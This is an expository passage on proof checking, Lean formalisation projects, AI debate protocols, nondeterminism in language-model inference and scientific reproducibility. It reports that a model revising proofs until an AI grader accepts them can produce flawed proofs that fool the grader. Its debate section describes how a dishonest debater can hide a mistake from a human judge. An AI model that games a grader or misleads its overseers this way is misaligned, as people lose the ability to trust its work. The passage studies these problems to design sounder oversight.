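share of accepted proofs that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

For GPT-5.5 in the table, t is 0.789 and f is 0.267. If half the candidates are right, about 75% of the accepted ones are right. If one in 100 is right, the figure falls to about 3%. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes an extreme case in which GPT-5 judged 48 attempts at two hard Olympiad problems, all of them wrong, and accepted seven. Its accuracy was 85%, even though every proof it accepted was wrong. A proof kernel almost never accepts a wrong proof, so it remains useful when a search produces millions of failures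 for each success.

Revising an answer until a judge accepts it can make the judge's verdict less reliable. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a system in which one copy of a model writes a proof, another grades it, and the first revises it in response. The paper suggests that this process can produce flawed proofs that look correct to the grader. When a model instead revises its work until Lean accepts it, the result is almost certain to be a valid proof of the formal statement.

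## Why can a proof be checked piece by piece, and can other arguments?

A kernel can check each step of a formal proof without looking at the rest, a property called local checkability. So strangers can divide up a long proof and use each other's lemmas without having to trust each other.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019. Two strings of n zeros and ones are neighbours if they differ in exactly one place. If you choose more than half of all the strings of length n, at least one chosen string has √n or more chosen neighbours. For example, there are 16 strings of length 4, so any nine of them include one with at least two neighbours among the nine.

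Huang's proof uses a matrix, a square table of numbers, with one row and one column for each string. Every matrix of this kind has a list of numbers called eigenvalues. The proof needs three lemmas about them:

- Half of the eigenvalues of Huang's matrix are √n, and the other half are −√n.
- If you delete k rows and the matching columns, the largest eigenvalue of what remains is at least as big as the (k + 1)th largest eigenvalue of the original.
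- If you keep only the rows and columns of the chosen strings, the largest eigenvalue is no bigger than the largest number of chosen neighbours that any chosen string has.

Choosing more than half of the strings means deleting fewer than half of the rows, so the largest eigenvalue of the remaining matrix is at least √n by the first two lemmas. The third lemma then implies that some chosen string has at least √n chosen neighbours. A reader can check this deduction without seeing a proof of any of the lemmas, and someone who has never heard of Huang's theorem can prove the second lemma.

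Lean allows the same division of labour. An author can prove the theorem from the three lemmas while each of them still has `sorry` in place of a proof. Once all three lemmas have proofs, the theorem is fully proved. This works only if nobody changes a lemma's statement after others have relied on it, and if no lemma depends on itself, directly or through other lemmas.

### The blueprint method

A blueprint is a plan for such a division. *LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone and colleagues) describes it as a dependency graph that links an informal explanation of the mathematics to the formal code. Terence Tao used one in November 2023, soon after he and three co-authors proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets whose members have unusually few different sums. *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (Hartnett) and *Proof assistants (part 2)* (Watkins, 2025)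 describe how the project worked.

1. Split the proof. A lemma in a typical paper might take 20 lines to prove, but Tao aimed for five.
2. State each lemma formally, with `sorry` in place of its proof.
3. Mark the dependencies. In the graph, rectangles are definitions and ellipses are lemmas or theorems, with an arrow from each one to whatever uses it.
4. Hand out the lemmas. On 22 November Tao posted a list of 22, and volunteers replied to claim them.
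5. Let the kernel accept or reject each proof.
6. Merge the accepted proofs. A lemma turns green on the graph when it is finished, and when the whole graph is green, the theorem has a complete proof.

Tao called the effect "decoupling". People could prove a lemma without understanding the whole argument, and people who understood the argument could improve the blueprint without knowing much about Lean. Tao estimated in *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?* (2023) that he had written only about 5% of the code. Floris van Doorn replied that it isn't easy to write a proof in enough detail for an outsider to work on a single lemma. Johan Commelin, who had led an earlier project, doubted that others could expect so much help, since this was a famous result by famous mathematicians.

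### Four projects

| Project | Who worked on it | Time | What they formalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | About a dozen mathematicians in the first six months | About 18 months, to July 2022 | A theorem by Peter Scholze |
| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa | About 30 people | About three weeks in 2023 | A 33-page paper |
| Equational Theories Project | Over 50 people, with automated provers | September 2024 to April 2025 | Answers to 22,028,942 questions |
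| Fermat's Last Theorem | Dozens of Claude agents | 11 days in August 2026 | 29,511 theorems, in 13 million lines |

Scholze wanted a formal proof because he wasn't sure his own was correct. According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math*, he had worked it out in his head over a week in 2019. Commelin posted pieces of the proof online for volunteers, and Scholze answered their questions. By the end of May 2021, they had verified the part he doubted most.

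The Equational Theories Project began with separate questions, each asking whether one algebraic law implies another, rather than with an existing proof to split. A single small example can answer many of them. In rock-paper-scissors, let x ∘ y be the winner when x plays y. The order of the players makes no difference, so the operation is commutative. But (rock ∘ paper) ∘ scissors is scissors, while rock ∘ (paper ∘ scissors) is rock, so it isn't associative. The commutative law therefore doesn't imply the associative law. Bolan and colleagues used 524 small operation tables like the one for this game to refute over 13.6 million implications.

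Bolan and colleagues formalised only 10,657 of the true implications and 586,925 of the false ones directly in Lean. Programs outside Lean derived the rest, for example by combining "A implies B" and "B implies C" into "A implies C". Lean's kernel therefore checked the direct proofs but not these derivations, although they say Lean could in principle check those too.

Claude's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of one another's work. Anthropic reports that the project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, Chen and colleagues' platform, where all the agents could see one dependency graph. Prove2Me marked the theorem "proved" on the evening of 17 August. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, this label meant only that each theorem had been proved assuming the statements below it in the graph. The team then recompiled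 all 29,511 theorems and built the whole tree as one project, to confirm that the pieces fitted together and used only Lean's three standard axioms. Buzzard writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he also ran comparator on the code.

### Choosing the right lemmas

A kernel doesn't check whether a lemma is worth proving. Some statements in Tao's blueprint omitted standard conditions. On Prove2Me, an agent built part of Huang's proof on a lemma that another agent then disproved, and the first agent had to add a missing condition. During the Fermat project, agents usually reviewed each other's statements before anyone tried to prove them. One false lemma still passed review, and another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about.

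Mistakes like these waste time but don't make the proof of the main theorem wrong. A false lemma has no proof, and a lemma that is too weak won't be enough to prove the step that depends on it. Experts therefore need to check only the main theorem's statement and definitions. Prove2Me also asks people to check a few milestone lemmas, mainly so that agents don't write incompatible versions of the same result.

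The intermediate statements matter more to anyone who wants to reuse them. Anthropic's proof contains only the special cases it needed from well-known theorems by Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet. Its documentation warns readers not to cite these as the general theorems.

### Worries about mass formalisation

In October 2026 seven leading formalisers, writing in a personal capacity, objected to calls to formalise all of mathematics as fast as possible. They argue in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that formal code is worth little if nobody uses it. When an AI company formalised a result on packing spheres, the human team already working on the result found it easier to throw away the company's code than to clean it up. The seven also worry that a mass of poor code would discourage people from doing the work properly, and write that "a lousy formalization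 of existing results is worse than no formalization at all".

In the Fermat code, for example, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are copies of code elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files, because agents proved each theorem in isolation. Updating the project to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib meant changing 26% of the proof files. Mathlib's maintainers could hardly take on such code even if they wanted to, since over 2,600 proposed changes were already open in mid-2026. Tau Ceti, the AI-generated library behind Axiom's classification of the finite simple groups, keeps its code separate from Mathlib, and humans are in charge of its Lean roadmap.

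Buzzard told Anthropic in September that AI formalisations were now "robust enough to be built upon", but six weeks later he and his co-authors wrote that the Fermat code probably had little lasting value. Both statements can be true, because the agents built thousands of theorems on top of each other, but the code lacks the general version of Ribet's theorem that a mathematician might look for. Local checks ensure that every lemma is correct, but someone still has to decide which lemmas a library should contain and in what form.

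### Checking a proof by reading a few bits

Even when each step is easy to check, a kernel has to check all of them. If a proof has a million lines and one is wrong, a reader who checks 100 lines at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. But computer scientists proved in 1992 that an author can rewrite a formal proof so that a spot check works. This result is called the PCP theorem, short for "probabilistically checkable proof".

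The checker reads the statement, then picks a few places in the rewritten proof at random and reads a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. It always accepts a correct proof that the author has rewritten properly. If no proof within the agreed length exists, it rejects at least half the time, whatever the author wrote. In that case, the chance that twenty independent checks all accept is less than one in a million.

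The rewriting spreads every mistake over much of the text. Suppose an author has to record two numbers, 2 and 5. The line y = 3x − 1 passes through 2 at x = 1 and 5 at x = 2, so the author writes down its values for x from 1 to 100, starting 2, 5, 8, 11. If the second number had been 6, the line would have been y = 4x − 2 and the list would have started 2, 6, 10, 14. Two different lines meet at most once, so these lists differ in 99 of their 100 places, and comparing them at one random place will almost certainly show a difference. A PCP does something similar with polynomials in many variables. The checker also has to test that the text comes from a polynomial, because a cheat could write anything.

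Only a formal proof can be rewritten this way, because the method turns the rule for each step into equations. There is no exact rule for deciding whether "the shop moved, so sales fell" is a good step. The author also needs the complete formal proof before starting, so the rewriting saves work only for the checker.

### A hundred steps at 99%

Now suppose that an informal argument has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and that each has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is

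0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To be 99% sure of the whole argument, we would need to be 99.99% sure of each step. If an argument had as many steps as Anthropic's proof has theorems, even 99.9% confidence in each step would leave only about a one in 7 trillion chance that every step was right. A proof kernel avoids this problem because it applies the same few rules at each step. If its code has no relevant bug, adding steps doesn't make the proof less reliable.

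The 37% figure depends on the steps being independent. If they all rely on the same data, they may mostly be right or wrong together, and the chance that every step is right could be as high as 99%. A conclusion can also be true if one argument for it fails. Doctors and historians often rely on several lines of evidence, and if two independent arguments each have a 37% chance of being sound, there is a 60% chance that at least one is.

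A more basic difficulty is that informal steps may not combine into a valid argument. Any US senator is an American citizen, and an American citizen is probably not a senator. Each statement is true, but together they suggest that a senator is probably not a senator. Judea Pearl pointed out in 1988 that logical rules work locally, but uncertain reasoning doesn't. A valid deduction stays valid whatever else we learn, while a step that contains "probably" can fail when we add another fact. Anyone checking such a step therefore has to know everything relevant, including how the earlier steps reached their conclusions.

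### Scientific papers and safety cases

Scientists build on earlier papers much as mathematicians build on lemmas. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* notes that no researcher can personally verify every result they need, so mathematicians tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. Scientists in other fields do the same, and a citation doesn't show how much the new paper depends on the old one. The old paper might supply a crucial measurement or just a sentence of background.

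This makes it hard to tell which later work is affected when a paper turns out to be wrong. In 2008 a medical journal retracted a trial of omega-3 supplements for lung patients because of falsified data. Jodi Schneider and colleagues looked at 112 later papers that cited the trial, and 107 didn't mention the retraction. Lean would automatically reject any proof that relied on a faulty lemma. Rejecting all 107 papers the same way would be too crude, because many of them might reach the same conclusions without the trial.

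Engineers mark dependencies more carefully in safety cases, which are arguments that a system such as a railway or a nuclear plant is safe enough to use. They split a claim like "this aircraft is safe to fly" into claims about each hazard, and split those again until they reach claims that tests and calculations can support. Different specialists can review different branches. But no procedure confirms that the branches together establish the main claim, as a kernel does for the steps of a proof, because someone may have left out a hazard.

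In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and partly blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. Nothing in the safety case showed that these dangers were missing, whereas Lean would have reported a missing lemma in Huang's proof.

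### Splitting questions and holding debates

People who oversee advanced AI may have to judge answers that are too complicated for them to check. One proposal is to split a question into smaller ones until a person or an AI system they already trust can answer each, then combine the answers. As with a safety case, someone has to decide whether the smaller questions cover the original one.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested another method in 2018, in which two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Suppose one presents an argument with 1,024 steps. The other says which half contains a mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, a single step remains, and the judge checks only that. A judge who checked one step at random would almost certainly miss a single mistake, but an opponent who knows where it is can lead the judge to it.

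In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious problem with this that they had found in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can make a long argument that contains a mistake neither side can locate. For example, quick tests can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing its factors. If a debater claims that such a number is prime because it has no factors in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half, the opponent knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which. The judge could run the test too in this case, but many questions have no such test. In a 100-step argument with one hidden mistake, an opponent who has to guess will pick a sound step 99% of the time, and the argument will then look sound to the judge.

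In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a solution called prover–estimator debate. One system, the prover, splits its claim into steps. The other, the estimator, only has to give each step a probability of being right. The prover can then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate moves to that step.

A simplified calculation shows why the estimator no longer loses just because it can't find a mistake. Suppose one of 100 steps is wrong and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being correct. Multiplying these gives the judge only 37% confidence in the argument, so the prover hasn't established its claim. The prover could object that 99% is too low for some step, but it would have to pick the step at random. It would be right by one percentage point for 99 of the steps and wrong by 99 points for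 the other, so it would gain nothing on average.

The proof that the honest prover wins assumes that there is a stable argument for the truth, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities change slightly. A chain of 100 necessary steps isn't stable, because its overall probability is 90% if each step is 99.9% likely but 37% if each is 99% likely, and a judge may be unable to tell which figure is right. An honest prover would therefore need a shorter argument, or one with several independent lines of support. Nobody has shown that every important truth has such an argument. Many mathematical theorems seem to have only long chains, which work because a kernel can check every step.

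## Why does rechecking a proof give the same answer when rerunning a study often does not?

Suppose a team reports that caffeine helps people remember words. A doubter could run the team's code on the team's data, analyse the same data differently, or run the experiment again with new people. People call all three "repeating the study". The table separates them, with the terms from the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) in the last column.

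| Name | Data | Method | Center's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Same | Same | Reproducibility |
| Reanalysis | Same | Another reasonable analysis | Robustness |
| Replication | New | Same question | Replicability |

Running a proof checker again on the same file replays the same computation. Running a different checker on that file is almost a replay, because both programs apply the same logical rules.

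### What makes replay work

A proof kernel compares symbols and calculates with exact whole numbers. It doesn't take measurements, use random numbers or read the clock, so running it again on another day doesn't change the result. Two people still need to run the same program on the same file to be sure of getting the same answer.

Sutherland therefore listed the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib behind his check of the Riemann proof (4.33.1 for both). He also published each file's hash, a 64-character code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single letter in the 62-gigabyte export would give a completely different hash, so anyone who downloads the export can confirm that it is the same file by calculating its hash and comparing it with his. He compared hashes for the challenge file himself, and his copy matched one from a separate public repository.

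Some of his runs still ended without a verdict. Lean4lean passed 175,182 of the 175,187 modules with its default settings, and the other five hit its step limit but passed when he raised it. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 couldn't check the export because they didn't support one type of definition in it, though a newer con-leche accepted the export. The copy of lean4lean in that release couldn't read files from version 4.33.

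None of these programs had found a mistake in the proof. A checker can accept a file, reject it or give up, and we learn nothing about the proof if it gives up. A limit on steps at least stops the program at the same point on every computer, while a limit on time or memory might stop a laptop but not a large server.

### What the stored file leaves out

The five modules needed so many steps because they have the checker carry out a calculation that isn't written out in the file. This is common, and Andrej Bauer points out in Mathematics and Computation's *What is a formal proof?* that even the compiled files Rocq saves are closer to instructions for rebuilding a derivation than to a complete one. The full derivation exists only while the checker runs. Bauer doesn't mind, because anyone who wants to go through it again can rerun the program.

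Günter Rote disagreed in the comments. He thought that only the full derivation should be called a "formal proof", and that every system should be able to output one, as the de Bruijn criterion requires. He also doubted that these derivations were too big to store. The Kepler project had produced a low-level record of its proof that was about 100 megabytes compressed and reportedly ran much faster than the original scripts.

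Bauer's answer works only if running the program is practical. The proof in Mian and Siddique (2026), *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10¹⁴*, takes too much computation to recheck routinely. A number is "powerful" if every prime that divides it does so at least twice, like 8 = 2³ and 9 = 3². Paul Erdős conjectured that three powerful numbers never come in a row. Mian and Siddique proved this in Lean for numbers up to 10¹⁴, using 3,524 certificates for this bound and a smaller one. For each certificate, the kernel searches one interval for odd powerful numbers that differ by two, such as 25 and 27.

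Checking all the certificates takes about 46 hours of processor time. Rerunning that check after every change, as software projects often do, would exceed the free allowance on the servers Mian and Siddique use. Their automatic check therefore covers only the general lemmas, and they provide logs of an earlier run for the certificates. They have left two known mistakes in the code's comments because the logs apply only to the exact files used in that run.

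A log is weaker evidence than a fresh check. One of the project's scripts filtered its log in a way that made a failed check look like a success, until Mian and Siddique noticed and fixed it. A sceptic with a large enough computer can still rerun everything, but most readers will rely on the logs.

### When the order of addition matters

Most scientific programs calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. For example, a computer that keeps three digits might have to add 1,000, 4 and 4.

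- If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again.
- If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8. Adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Real computers keep more digits, but the same thing happens. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a short program adds eight numbers that should sum to zero. It adds them in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

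Computers round the same way every time, so the same additions in the same order always give the same total. But fast chips split a long sum into groups, add up the groups at the same time and then combine the results. If the software groups the numbers differently on the next run, different rounding may change the total.

### Why language models vary at temperature zero

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses among them. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer.

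In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place where Feynman was born. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The lab found that the cause was other people's requests. A server handles many requests together in a batch, which gets bigger when the server is busy. The software groups its additions differently for different batch sizes, and this can change the rounding in the calculations for your request. People often blamed the chip's many cores, which can finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the routines that language models normally use don't depend on which core finishes first.

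A tiny change can affect which token a model picks when two are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example where "know" beat "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" won by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the answer can then differ too.

The lab fixed this by grouping the additions in the same way for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, the fix increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case where one request that needed an exactly repeatable answer cut the whole server's output by 56%.

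This slowdown has since shrunk a lot. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept more of the fast routines and fixed only the choices that depended on the batch. After they tuned the system for each level of traffic, each token took 4–17% longer than normal. Without the fix, a change in traffic alone changed the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

Fixing the grouping for every batch size doesn't make different computers produce the same output. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a 16-bit number format called BF16, a small reasoning model's accuracy on one set of competition problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, which have much smaller rounding errors, the accuracy was the same every time.

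The number format can change a model's output even on the same chip. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that repeated runs matched exactly within one format, but switching between BF16 and another 16-bit format changed the text for 49–100% of prompts, depending on the model and task. Many of the differences were harmless. One model's answers to a set of programming problems matched word for word across formats only 26% of the time, but 98% of the pairs had the same outcome when run.

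Two popular server programs, vLLM and SGLang, now have modes that are meant to give repeatable results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested two versions of each mode. With one model, three of the four passed every test, but with another, all four sometimes gave different numbers. For example, the numbers could change when the server reused stored work from an earlier request. Qin and colleagues then built their own server program and a formal proof that such changes can't affect its output. Its output matched in all 5,488 comparisons. The proof assumes, among other things, that the compiler for the chip's routines works correctly.

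### How often does scientific code give the same result?

Many scientists publish their analyses as Jupyter notebooks, which combine code, its output and explanations in one document. For *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2024) collected the notebooks behind 3,467 papers and tried to rerun them automatically.

| Stage | Notebooks left |
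|---|---|
| Found online | 27,271 |
| Written in Python | 22,578 |
| Listed the software packages they needed | 15,817 |
| All listed packages installed | 10,388 |
| Ran without errors | 1,203 |
| Gave identical results | 879 |

Only 8% of the notebooks whose packages installed gave identical results. The main problem was getting old code to run, since 73% of the notebooks that ran without errors gave identical results. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) cites a similar finding by Pimentel and colleagues, who could run 24% of notebooks and got the same output from 4%.

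One possible remedy is a container, a sealed bundle that holds a program and all the software it needs. Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026), in *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, automatically built containers for 443 notebooks from 116 online code repositories. This fixed 64 of 96 earlier failures to install packages, but only 15 notebooks (3.4%) matched the original in every block of code. Many still stopped because a package or data file was missing.

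The containers also couldn't recover information that the scientists had never recorded. Seventy-nine of the repositories had no standard list of packages, so the system could work out the packages' names from the code but not which versions the scientists had used. About a quarter of the notebooks (114) contained code whose result can change between runs, such as code that generates a random number or reads the current time. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that a paper is wrong, because a notebook that prints the current date will fail this test when it is rerun on another day.

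The SCORE project's 865 researchers studied results published in the social and behavioural sciences from 2009 to 2018. The Center for Open Science, which coordinated much of the work, reports that data was available for only 24% of a sample of 600 papers. Researchers tried to reproduce the results of 143 papers, and matched them precisely for 54% and at least approximately for 74%.

Success depended heavily on what the original scientists had shared. With both data and code, researchers precisely reproduced 77% of the papers. When they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as a census, they precisely reproduced 11%. Rebuilding was harder than rerunning shared code on shared data because they had to guess how the first team had selected and cleaned the data. Many journals have since begun to require authors to share data and code, so newer papers may be easier to reproduce.

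### Choices made before the code runs

Sharing everything lets other people repeat a calculation, but they might have chosen a different one. Suppose five people who took caffeine in the experiment remember 12, 13, 14, 15 and 1 words, and the last of them fell asleep. Five who took a placebo remember 11, 12, 12, 12 and 13.

- If an analyst includes everyone, the caffeine group averages 11 words and the placebo group 12, so caffeine seems to harm memory.
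- If an analyst leaves out the sleeper, the caffeine group averages 13.5, so caffeine seems to help.

Both analyses are easy to rerun, and each will always give the same result. An analyst could defend excluding participants who fell asleep, because someone asleep can't do a memory test, or keeping them, because the caffeine may have worn off and caused the sleepiness.

The SCORE project measured how much such choices affect results. For each of 100 papers, at least five analysts independently used the same data to answer the same question, and each chose their own method of analysis. The project compared their results using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups.

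| Compared with the original paper | Share of reanalyses |
|---|---|
| Effect within 0.05 of the original | 34% |
| Effect within 0.20 of the original | 57% |
| Same conclusion | 74% |
| No effect, or inconclusive | 24% |
| Opposite conclusion | 2% |

If a paper reported an effect of 0.30, the narrow range would run from 0.25 to 0.35 and the wide one from 0.10 to 0.50. Of the reanalyses, 43% fell outside even the wide range. They reached the original conclusion more often than they matched the original effect, but a reader who saw only one analysis could not tell how much the result depended on the analyst.

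Replay and reanalysis can't replace new data, but van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) warn in *Evaluation of replication success* that one original study and one replication often can't settle a question either. The Center for Open Science found only modest correlations between the kinds of test, so a paper that passes one may well fail another.

### What replay is good for

Replay still helps catch tampering and slips. If someone changes a figure in a results table by hand, rerunning the code will give the original figure. Samuel and Mietchen mention an epidemiology paper whose published notebook let others repeat its calculations, which eventually led to the paper's retraction.

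Exactly repeatable answers could also help settle disputes about AI systems. If a company claims that its model gave a customer a certain answer, an auditor could run the same model with the same question and settings and compare the text. If the company's server gives exactly repeatable answers, a mismatch shows that something in the record or the set-up is wrong. On an ordinary server, the text might differ only because the server was busier during one of the runs.

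Exact repetition can make an answer look more certain than it is. A model that ranks "have" above "know" by a hundredth of a percentage point will produce "have" every time if nothing in the calculation changes. Yuan and colleagues recommend that researchers with enough resources run a model many times with some randomness, then report the average and the error bars.

Replay also repeats mistakes. The kernel with the Collatz bug would have accepted Kumar's false proof every time it ran, and a server that meets Qin and colleagues' definition of determinism could give the same wrong answer every time. The problem is more serious outside mathematics, because rerunning a study's code only repeats the calculation, whereas rechecking a proof tests every step against the rules of logic again. If the code converts pounds to kilograms by multiplying by 2.2 instead of dividing, it will make the same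 mistake on every computer. Someone might notice the error by reading the code, or by seeing that the average patient weight comes out at an implausible 370 kilograms.

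## What do fixed axioms settle that claims about the world leave open?

Anyone checking a Lean proof can find out in advance which assumptions it may use. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, traces this to David Hilbert's definition of a proof from about a hundred years ago.

### Auditing Lean's three axioms

The Riemann proof used the same three axioms as most mathematics in Lean.

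- `propext`: if two statements each imply the other, they are equal, so a proof can swap one for the other anywhere. "n is even" and "n + 1 is odd" are an example.
- `Classical.choice`: if a collection is not empty, Lean can produce a member of it, even if nobody knows how to calculate one. Lean Forward's course notes add that this implies the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false.
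- `Quot.sound`: if someone builds new objects by merging related old ones, the related ones become equal. For example, one can build fractions from pairs of whole numbers, and the axiom makes (1, 2) and (2, 4) the same fraction.

Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a proof uses, including those used by the results it cites. Colboubrani (2025) collected examples, including Lean's proof that 1 + 1 = 2, which uses no axioms. The list describes one proof, and another proof of the same theorem might need fewer axioms. In an online discussion (Testa and Buzzard, 2026), Buzzard pointed out that Mathlib's standard tactics sometimes use the axiom of choice when they don't need it.

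An audit can't show that the axioms are consistent, and the *Axioms* chapter of Lean's reference manual warns that Lean can't check this for new ones. Even an axiom that looks reasonable can introduce a contradiction. Suppose a function works on lists of any kind of item. Converting the items before applying the function seems like it should give the same result as converting them afterwards. This is true of reversing a list. If each letter is converted to its position in the alphabet, A, B, C becomes 3, 2, 1 either way.

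But Lean's axioms also allow a function that returns an empty list if the items are numbers, and otherwise returns the list unchanged. If the list contains only A, converting first gives the function a list of numbers, so it returns an empty list. Converting afterwards gives a list containing 1, because the function leaves the original list unchanged. An axiom that the order never matters would make these two lists equal, which is a contradiction.

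If a system proves both P and "not P", it can prove any statement, such as 2 = 5. "P or 2 = 5" follows from P, and "not P" rules out P, so 2 = 5.

### Why new information can't remove a theorem

The five-line derivation of C used the premises A, A → B and B → C. If someone adds a fourth premise, the checker still accepts the derivation, because the first three premises are still in the list and the two modus ponens steps haven't changed. Logicians call this property monotonicity. Whatever follows from a set of premises also follows from any larger set that contains those premises.

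This holds even if the new premise is "not C". In the bus example, C was "the bus will be late". If the bus arrives on time and we add that as a premise, the derivation of C is still valid, but the premises now contradict each other, so someone has to decide which axiom or other premise to give up.

### Statements the axioms don't settle

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system containing basic arithmetic, with axioms a program can recognise, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. Later work by Church and Turing gives a short argument for this. If the axioms settled every statement, a program could search through all strings of symbols until it found a proof of a given statement or of its negation. The program could then determine whether any statement has a proof, which no program can do.

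If every truth about whole numbers were an axiom, the axioms would settle every statement about them. But as *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) explains, no program could then determine whether a given line of a proof was an axiom, so nobody could check proofs mechanically.

Stronger axioms settle some questions that weaker ones leave open. One example involves Goodstein sequences, which start with a whole number written in powers of 2, such as 3 = 2 + 1. The next term comes from changing every 2 to a 3, including any in exponents, and subtracting 1. The term after that comes from writing the result in powers of 3, changing every 3 to a 4 and subtracting 1, and so on. Starting from 3 gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4 gives 4, 26, 41, 60, and the number of steps before the sequence reaches 0 has over 100 million digits. Goodstein's theorem is that every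 such sequence eventually reaches 0. It can be proved in set theory but not in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

Standard set theory leaves the continuum hypothesis open. The hypothesis is that every infinite set of points on a line can be paired off either with the whole numbers or with all the points on the line. Gödel described a universe of sets that satisfies the axioms and in which the hypothesis is true. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed how to add points to such a universe so that the hypothesis becomes false. The axioms, if consistent, therefore can't prove or refute it. Lean's axioms don't settle it either. One author could add the hypothesis as a fourth axiom and another could add its negation, and an audit of their theorems would show which one each had used.

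### Consistent if something else is

A consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so mathematicians compare systems instead. Hales describes how, in 1997, Benjamin Werner translated set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and translated a version of that type theory back into set theory with inaccessible cardinals added. If the type theory proved that 2 = 5, translating the proof would produce a contradiction in the extended set theory, so the type theory is consistent if the extended set theory is.

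Someone who doubts the second system gains nothing from this. The remaining evidence is experience. Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, quotes Gödel's remark that the usual way of building sets in stages, from objects already available, has never led to a contradiction. Scientists have the same kind of evidence for a well-tested theory. Mathematicians have now used this method for over a century without finding a contradiction, but they had also worked with an earlier idea of sets for about 25 years before Russell found his paradox.

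### What is a polyhedron?

Axioms give lasting results only about concepts with fixed definitions, and mathematicians often worked with a concept for centuries before they defined it. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, recounts one example as a classroom dialogue, with the real history in footnotes.

In the 1750s Leonhard Euler noticed a pattern in polyhedra, solids with flat faces. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof in 1813, based on this idea:

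1. Imagine that the surface is rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. F has dropped by 1, so the total should now be 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and one corner, so the total again stays the same.
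4. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

Many mathematicians thought this put the formula beyond doubt, but others found counterexamples. Its defenders replied with narrower definitions of "polyhedron", which led to further counterexamples.

| Definition of a polyhedron | Counterexample | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|
| A solid whose surface consists of polygons | A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 4 |
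| A surface made of polygons | Two triangular pyramids that share an edge | 3 |
| As above, with exactly two polygons at each edge and a route between any two that avoids the corners | A picture frame | 0 |
| As above, and through any point some plane cuts the surface in a single polygon | A cylinder, with 3 faces, 2 edges and no corners | 1 |

The argument went on until Henri Poincaré's work in 1899, according to *Polyhedra and the Abominations of Leviticus*. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) notes that the formula turned out to hold for the polyhedra that could be inflated into a sphere. A picture frame would inflate into a ring. Shapiro thinks that nothing mathematicians had said or done before the dispute determined whether a picture frame was a polyhedron, so they had to decide.

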